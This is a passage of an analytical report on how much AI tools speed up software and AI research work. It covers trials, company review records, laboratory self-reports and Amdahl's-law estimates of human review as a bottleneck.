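*M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time by hand and *w* the share of drafts that pass. A draft passes if a grader prefers it to the human expert's version, which happened with 39 per cent of GPT-5's drafts. If the expert reviews one draft and does the job by hand when it fails, the average time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, which is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12. If the expert instead requests new drafts until one passes, the average time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or about 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

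| Model | Drafts that pass | Speed-up, model time alone | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model, GPT-4o, is the only one that makes the job slower. Reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes and saves 404 minutes of work if the draft passes, so the expert gains time only if more than about 27 per cent of drafts pass. This is Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for an overloaded team, applied to a single task. Making GPT-5 ten times faster would raise the speed-up from a single try only from 1.12 to 1.14, while halving the review time would raise it to 1.32.

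### What the formula assumes

The paper combines separately measured or collected times, without anyone having carried out these workflows. The experts reported how long the tasks took them by hand, and other experts then checked those times.

The formula treats a draft that doesn't pass as worthless, and it counts a tie with the human version as a failure. When other experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they called only about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human version, and some raters preferred the model's. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, the one-try speed-up would be about 2.2. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from nothing to a full redo and gets a speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure comes from Amdahl's formula, because the expert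 still spends 109 minutes on review.

The 109-minute figure is also uncertain. The graders were ranking two or more pieces of work, which probably takes longer than reading one. But having another version to compare can make errors easier to spot, and a reviewer in an office usually has only one.

The formula also assumes that reviewers miss nothing and that work done by hand needs no review. If an expert's own work also needed 109 minutes of review, the one-try speed-up would rise to 1.20. The calculation for repeated tries assumes that each new draft has the same chance of passing. According to the paper, this understates the speed-up, since people improve their instructions and get quicker at reviewing. It could also overstate the speed-up, because a model that fails a task once may fail it every time.

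The formula leaves out the time spent giving instructions. The tasks came with full written requests, and when the researchers cut these to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5's work got worse. In an ordinary office, somebody has to supply the missing detail before or after the draft.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR timed 16 developers doing tasks from start to finish on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for that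 task with equal probability.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards. The trial therefore measured the developer's working time, which includes instructing the AI and checking and fixing its output, but not the reviewer's time or the wait for a review.

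Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), which is a speed-up factor of 0.84. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (about 0.6), so they knew which tasks were long and were wrong mainly about the effect of AI. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

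Becker and colleagues also labelled 84 hours of screen recordings, covering 74 tasks, at intervals of about 10 seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4 per cent waiting for the AI, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often.

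If these shares held for all the tasks, an AI that answered instantly would have removed the 4 per cent of time spent waiting and left developers about 14 per cent slower than without AI. Removing the review time as well would still have left them about 4 per cent slower. Waiting and reviewing together therefore don't fully explain the result, though both may have had side effects that the labels don't capture, such as breaking a developer's concentration.

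Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, AI output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI code. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test each cause separately, but they suggest that a newcomer to a project, or someone starting a small one, could have gained from the same tools.

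The size of the slowdown also depends on how one averages it. Lijo reproduced the 19 per cent from METR's public data and found that AI raised total hours by 24 per cent, a figure that gives more weight to long tasks, whereas the 19 per cent describes a typical task. A stricter method for a sample of only 16 developers gives an interval that just includes zero. Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of tasks.

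The result is decent evidence that these early-2025 tools did not save experienced people much time on code they knew well. It is much stronger evidence that people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR printed these savings as negative speed-ups, which are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from a 19 per cent slowdown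 to an 18 per cent saving.

METR doesn't trust either estimate. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

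Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the others. Across all ten, AI saves 25 per cent of the time. If the developer withholds two of the five tasks where AI helps from the experiment, it finds a saving of only 19 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025.

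*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks. It estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent, using assumptions that deliberately lean towards high speed-ups. Its author doesn't offer this as a best guess, and the true figure could be higher if the people who refused to take part gain far more from AI than anyone who stayed.

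### How fast people think they are

Self-reported speed-ups from 2026 are much higher than any METR has measured in a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found a median reported speed-up of threefold. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

People who had read METR's earlier results may have been more cautious. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 trial made their answers more accurate. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect finished public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

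Developers in the 2025 trial believed they had saved 20 per cent of their time, which amounts to a speed-up of 1.25, about one and a half times the measured 0.84. If people in 2026 were overestimating by the same factor, a reported speed-up of 3 would mean a real one of about 2. There is no particular reason to think the factor has stayed the same, since the tools and the people are different, and only about 2 per cent of those METR emailed responded. Still, self-reports can be badly inflated and reflect a large gain. Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's staff survey, which had no measured times to compare its answers with.

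### What counts as time saved

A person can also finish sooner by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in 6 minutes. On what Lijo calls the "stopwatch view", the second analyst has saved more time. The "ledger view" also counts the time somebody will have to spend dealing with the two wrong figures the second analyst left in.

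To compare results of different quality, Lijo calculates a break-even cost:

break-even cost of a mistake = minutes saved per task / extra mistakes per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra mistakes per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if fixing each extra mistake takes less than ten hours on average (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes).

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so they would break even if each extra wrong answer lost about 47 minutes. A client who acted on a wrong answer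 would probably lose more than that.

On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants took 25 per cent less time and produced better work. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo also summarises, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better. Lijo's figures for these trials give total time and quality but don't separate time spent producing an answer from time spent checking it, so they can't show how much of the consultants' time saving came from reading less carefully.

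Lijo also models how long a careful person should check a draft. In the example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find a mistake if there is one, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with it later if nobody notices. Checking saves time only if more than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain a mistake. If 10 per cent do, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and if 1 per cent do, it is less than a minute.

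In this model, someone who checks each draft for the optimal time misses mistakes in 0.85 per cent of drafts, whether the AI errs in 30 per cent of them or 2 per cent. A more reliable AI therefore shortens the checking but does not improve the finished work. If the true error rate is above about 8.5 per cent, someone who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is would save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but would lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed mistakes are counted.

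The exact figures assume a particular pattern in how quickly people find mistakes, and the simple relation between error rate and checking time does not hold under other patterns. Lijo, an independent researcher who prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude, tested part of the model on an AI reviewer but not on people. When 30 per cent of drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewer was told the true rate, it let none through. When it was told the rate was 3 per cent, it made far fewer checks and let a wrong figure through in 9 of 40 drafts.

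### Parallel agents, longer projects and newer models

METR's trials time each task separately, which works badly when a developer runs several agents and the tasks overlap. In the follow-up, some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) takes another approach, analyzing 5,305 records of work with the coding agent Claude Code by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR divided this estimate by the person's active time, counting each 10-minute period in which they typed at least one message. A period counted once even if the person directed three agents during it.

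The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This is consistent with parallel agents raising throughput, but seven people are too few to show that they caused the difference. METR treats the ratios as soft upper bounds because people use Claude Code where they expect it to do well, sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped, and because the AI model's estimates were usually longer than people's. The method also counts only active time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone waited for an accepted result.

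Assigning AI task by task also leaves the rest of the work unchanged. The developers in METR's trials submitted their code to the same projects, with the same reviewers and standards, whether or not they had used AI. A firm that expected fast agents could divide up its work differently, write more automated tests or change who approves what. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks. This would let developers rearrange their own work, but it would give less precise results and deter even more of the people who won't work without AI.

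Developers in the 2025 trial had to split any task they expected to take more than two hours, and GDPval's tasks are self-contained, with no conversation along the way. Neither design can show whether small misunderstandings build up over the months of a long project, or whether code that an AI wrote quickly takes longer to change a year later.

The models in these experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026. If a better model's drafts passed 80 per cent of the time instead of 39, the one-try speed-up under GDPval's formula would rise from 1.12 to about 2.1, assuming that review still took 109 minutes. Better drafts might take less time to review, or more if the remaining mistakes were harder to find.

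## What firms and AI laboratories have recorded

Company records are harder to interpret than METR's trials because AI use isn't assigned at random, but they cover periods when everyone speeds up at once and someone has to review the extra work.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, sells software to other businesses and did not limit its engineers' use of AI tools.

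The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout opened 2.3 times as many, so hiring doesn't explain the rise.

AI may not explain all of it either. The early adopters were already far more prolific than their colleagues before they started using AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate its effect. He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. The gain was only about 12 per cent when a developer started, and grew as people used the tools more.

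Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't yet started using AI, put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in the simplest analysis. Neither of the stricter estimates is statistically significant at the usual level. Both probably understate the effect, because the methods assume that the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 would have happened without AI. The study is good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

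Everyone knew the target, but developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet it, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that added features rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, but the records can't show whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for faults in the new AI-written code.

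### Who read the extra changes

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The review queue would normally keep growing under these conditions, but the company mostly avoided this by having people read a smaller share of the changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

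These are shares of a growing total. Applying them to the average developer's output gives approximate monthly numbers, if the starting shares hold for early 2025:

| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 8 | 9 |
| A human approved without comment | 11 | 21 |
| No human review | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 21 | 44 |

Nearly all of the doubling consists of changes that people either approved without comment or never reviewed. The number of changes that people commented on rose by only about 13 per cent per developer. Some approvals without comment no doubt follow a careful reading. But the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had hardly any more time for careful reading.

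The quality measures available to He and colleagues barely changed. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

This is some reassurance that quality didn't collapse, but it is weak evidence that the missing reviews had been unnecessary. The merge rate depends on how lenient the reviewers are, and people undo a faulty change only after they notice the fault. The measures also don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

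The company's throughput doubled, but its overall time from first commit to merge rose. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably not spent on rework.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. This bound applies only to firms using the tools of that period, and better models could produce larger gains. The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the latter estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The smaller gain in older projects fits the slowdown METR found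 among developers on large, mature projects.

Review has held up better in some public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use were formally reviewed by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

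The review rate fell below 30 per cent for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are or which projects they work on. Traceable AI use reached 17 per cent of all pull requests, but this is a minimum, so the comparison group must also contain some AI-written code.

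### From code to releases

A merged change is not yet a product people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to their releases, the numbered versions they publish for others. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

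The paper covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work alone until a task is done. Together, they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180 per cent. Releases rose by 30 per cent.

Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed in 1990 to run Amdahl's formula backwards, so that someone who had measured a parallel program's speed-up could work out how much of the program was still sequential. Let *h* be the share of the original time that got no faster (1 − *p* in the billing job), with *s* and *S* again the speed-ups of the faster step and of the whole job. Solving the formula for *h* gives:

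h = (1/S − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s)

With *s* at 2.8 and *S* at 1.3, *h* is (0.769 − 0.357) ÷ 0.643, or about 64 per cent. In a 100-hour job, for example, the 64 slow hours stay as they are and the other 36 shrink to 13, so the job takes 77 hours and is done 1.3 times as fast. If *h* stayed at 64 per cent, even instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 1.56.

The result depends on which count represents coding:

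| Count used for coding | Growth | Implied share that got no faster |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 76% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 69% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 62% |

The figures for commits and releases are also mismatched, because only the commit figure includes the effect of autonomous agents. The release figure counts that effect as zero, since agents can't publish a release themselves. Leaving agents out of both gives 2.4 for commits and 1.3 for releases, and an implied share of 60 per cent.

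Karp and Flatt's method is most useful when applied at several speeds. If the implied share of slow work stays the same as the machine gets faster, the slow part is probably fixed. If the share rises, the extra speed may be creating more work, such as coordination. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by a factor of 1.36 and releases by 1.10, which implies a share of 65 per cent. With interactive agents, the factors were 2.09 and 1.20, which imply 68 per cent. The similarity suggests a fixed slow part but may be chance, because the estimate for releases with autocomplete is so imprecise that the first share could be anywhere from about 42 to 92 per cent.

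### Why the 64 per cent is only a rough guide

The formula uses the time taken to do the same job, but these figures count output, and nobody measured how long a release took. If developers with AI put 1.5 times as much work into each release, the amount of work released rose 1.95 times and the implied share falls from 64 to 24 per cent. A team that publishes a new version every month would show no rise in releases however much faster it worked.

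Oversight is only part of the slow work, which also includes working out what to build, running tests, packaging the software and waiting for other people's code. Demirer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of human bottlenecks such as review. This is plausible, but their data don't show how the remaining time is divided among these activities.

Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to do more work. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found that they still made 23 per cent more commits months later. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if none of it is, a bias of this size would explain little of the 109 per cent rise in commits with interactive agents, but it could account for the whole 20 per cent rise in releases if it affected those too. The paper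 is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and Demirer and colleagues note that such papers have not been peer reviewed.

A further limit may apply after release. The number of new apps has risen on several large marketplaces since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen on any of the four marketplaces the paper covers. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, a delay that faster review wouldn't shorten.

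The paper also fits its results to a formula like the one used earlier for the billing job, and estimates the elasticity of substitution between code and later human effort at 0.25. At that value, extra code replaces very little of the effort. The maximum gain depends heavily on whether people can move their time between stages. Demirer and colleagues hold human hours at each later stage fixed, which corresponds to *r* = −3. With a 10 per cent human share, as in the billing job, the gain could then not exceed 2.2 times. If people could shift their hours to the stages with the most work waiting, the same elasticity would correspond to *r* = −0.75 and a maximum gain of about 21.5 times.

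The paper calls the fixed hours a significant simplification. At the company with the twofold target, the number of people reviewing rose by half, so at least some hours are not fixed.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic published figures about its own research in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in September. All the figures are self-reported. Some are counts from company records, one is based on what staff believe about themselves, and others are an AI model's ratings of records of people's work.

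| Company | What the figure covers | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged lines of code per engineer per day, against 2024 | 8 times | Company's count |
| Anthropic | Research staff's output, against having no AI | 4 times (median) | Staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic | Sessions on open-ended problems that succeeded without correction | 76% | Rating by Claude |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per day of human work | 3.1 workdays | Company's count |
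| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | Over half | Rating by an AI classifier |

The eightfold rise in merged code is the firmest of Anthropic's numbers, but also the hardest to interpret. The company gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2025 and then rose, so if the baseline includes 2025, the rise since 2024 would be slightly more than eightfold.

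In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4, almost the same as Anthropic's figure, but raised releases by a factor of only 1.2. The release figure can't be applied directly to Anthropic, because Anthropic's main products are AI models and it counts only lines that reached its production code, which is a stricter test. But an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a small rise in what an organisation finishes.

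The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, with what they would have produced without AI. The comparison covered only projects they would have taken on anyway, which usefully excludes work people do only because AI has made it easy.

Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases. It also cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. If the respondents overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the real gain would be about 2.7 times.

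Kwa reaches a similar figure from the code count, without using the poll. Assuming again that coding took half of a researcher's original time, writing eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if *r* is near 0. Changing *r* makes little difference. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would also have freed a lot of time for everything else.

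The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps most with unimportant code. It falls to about 2 if the new code is also nearly twice as wordy as the old. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

This reasoning conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub data. Kwa calculates that even an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers write code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it, which he considers implausible. However, his estimate relates coding to all other research work, while the GitHub estimate relates code to the human effort of turning it into a release.

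### Faster staff and slower progress

Anthropic makes a much more modest claim about its overall progress. Kwa quotes the system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report released with the model in April 2026) as saying that AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the company's pace of AI progress. The system card also describes the acceleration as concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgement.

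The company's statements can all be true, because AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In Kwa's formula, staff who work 2.5 times faster would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the pace of progress would take staff who work about 3.5 times faster. Redwood Research's estimate for doubling the pace is 5.3 times, so these figures are uncertain. But in the formula, limited computing power accounts for the whole gap between faster staff and faster progress. It would be wrong to blame human oversight for all of the gap between eight times the code and less than twice the progress.

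People slow some of the work. Anthropic reports a bottleneck in code review, though it gives no waiting times. It also reports having more ideas, projects and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. Choosing among them is part of setting direction, so the pressure has appeared both where people set direction and where they review the work.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how much of a research project can run without people once they have set it up. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment.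 The agents could go so long without a check because their results were scored automatically, and few research questions have such a score. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to the company's full-scale models.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of five months earlier.

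These were moments when the person had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. On those figures, Claude's suggestion would be better more than half the time only if at least two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were weak. Advice from a model that identifies some bad decisions could still save a lot of time, but a person would have to read it and choose.

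### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached this goal. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own questions and need less supervision.

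Under the definition of the intern, humans keep both roles. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or stop. Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning.

By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours for each eight-hour day. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The mid-August ratio could reflect three agents running while the researcher is at work, or one running day and night. The ratio measures how long agents run, so slower agents would raise it, just as slower robots raised fan-out.

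Other records suggest that agents have reduced some of the time researchers spend waiting for colleagues. Posts have declined in an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask colleagues for technical help. Fewer people attend teams' office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers who no longer wait for a colleague's answer save time without any loss of oversight, because the colleague wasn't approving anything.

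Figures on intervention measure oversight more directly. OpenAI had an AI classifier read records of its researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4–8 hours.

OpenAI's figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 76 per cent. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no correction, while OpenAI counts tasks that succeeded with help and leaves out failures. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which could be the hardest for a person to check.

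How much an intervention slows the work depends on how long the agent waits for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does a six-hour task in 1 hour, that half of the tasks need one intervention, and that each intervention delays the agent by 2 hours. The average task then takes 2 hours, a speed-up of 3. Making the agent ten times faster would cut the average to 1.1 hours, a speed-up of about 5.5. Keeping the original agent but cutting each delay to 12 minutes would give the same average.

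## Interviews and models about automated AI research

Human oversight can't slow AI research by more than removing people would speed it up. If a company would work only twice as fast without people, keeping them gives up at most half of the possible speed, but if it would work a hundred times as fast, even a short human step could take away most of the gain. No laboratory has run without people, so the evidence comes from researchers' guesses about such a company and economists' models of it.

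### Five researchers and an automated company

In March 2024, Forethought held its five interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario they discussed, the 30 faster copies of each employee had only that person's skills. The company could run the copies without taking computing power from its experiments, and its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

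The researchers estimated how long this company would need for a given amount of progress.

| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time in the automated company | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | About 4 months | 10 |
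| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the estimates as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up, although the lowest is 1.5-fold. None of the researchers expected the overall pace to rise 30-fold, let alone 900-fold. Researchers 1 and 5 thought the gain would grow over longer periods, while researcher 4 thought it would shrink.

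Karp and Flatt proposed using Amdahl's formula to calculate the share of work that stays slow from the overall speed-up. For a speed-up of 2, about half of today's research time would stay slow. For a speed-up of 20, the share would be between 2 and 5 per cent, depending on how much the extra copies help.

Most of the researchers thought experiments would be the slow part. Testing an idea for a better AI model usually means training a model, which takes computing power and time no matter how quickly someone had the idea. One researcher said experiments were already queuing for computing power, so more thinking would mostly add to the queue.

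The copies could still get more out of each experiment by avoiding bugs, stopping hopeless runs early, choosing better questions and testing ideas on small models first. But some methods work only at large scale, so a small test could wrongly rule them out. One researcher said that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The estimates for these savings differ even more than the overall ones. Researcher 5 thought that experiments without bugs would go 5 per cent faster, while researchers 3 and 4 thought they would go two to five times faster. Estimates of the speed-up from better allocation of staff and computing power ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of between 10 and 100. One interviewee worried that so many copies would slow each other down by reviewing each other's code. In that case, review would still take time even without people.

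Five people are too few to establish a range, and Forethought found these five through its own professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The five also gave their estimates before AI agents wrote much of the laboratories' code. The reasons they gave are more useful than their estimates. They agreed on the main reason but disagreed about how far a company could work around it.

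Forethought didn't ask what would happen if people kept the right to approve the work, but the estimates imply that the effect would depend heavily on how much everything else sped up. If human approval took 5 per cent of the original time and everything else sped up as the researchers guessed, keeping the approval would lower the speed-up from 2 to 1.9 at the low end of Forethought's range and from 20 to about 10 at the high end.

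### When experiments take longer than review

A hypothetical research project takes 100 hours. Researchers spend 50 hours thinking, coding and analysing, and wait 40 hours for experiments to run. A senior colleague spends the other 10 hours reviewing the work. If AI does the thinking, coding and analysis instantly, 50 hours remain and the project is 2 times faster. Removing the review as well leaves the 40 hours of experiments, which raises the speed-up only to 2.5 times.

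A company in this position gains little by giving up human review. It gains more if AI can also get the same knowledge from fewer or smaller experiments. In every row of the table, AI does the researchers' part instantly.

| Time waiting for experiments | Speed-up with human review | Speed-up without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 hours | 3.3 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 7.1 | 25 |
| 24 minutes | 9.6 | 250 |

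The review takes 10 hours in every row, but the pressure to drop it grows as the experiments shrink. People who expect a shortage of computing power to hold research back for years therefore have less reason to worry about delays from oversight than people who expect AI to find ways around that shortage.

The table assumes that the review and the experiments don't overlap. If the colleague can review one set of results while the next experiment runs, the review may add no time when experiments take 40 hours. When they take 4 hours, the machines will sit idle until the colleague finishes, however the work is scheduled.

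### The argument over AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario depends on speed-ups far greater than any in the interviews. The software developer Steve Newman critiques the forecast behind it in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without more computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The last column of the table shows the first estimate divided by the second.

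| From | To | Time for people alone | Speed-up at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

More than a century of work then fits into 22 months, or less if the speed-up keeps rising between milestones. Newman objected that this is possible only if AI speeds up practically every detail of the research. A comment under the essay gives the example of research made up of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least 1 per cent of the work stays slow, and the research can go at most 100 times as fast.

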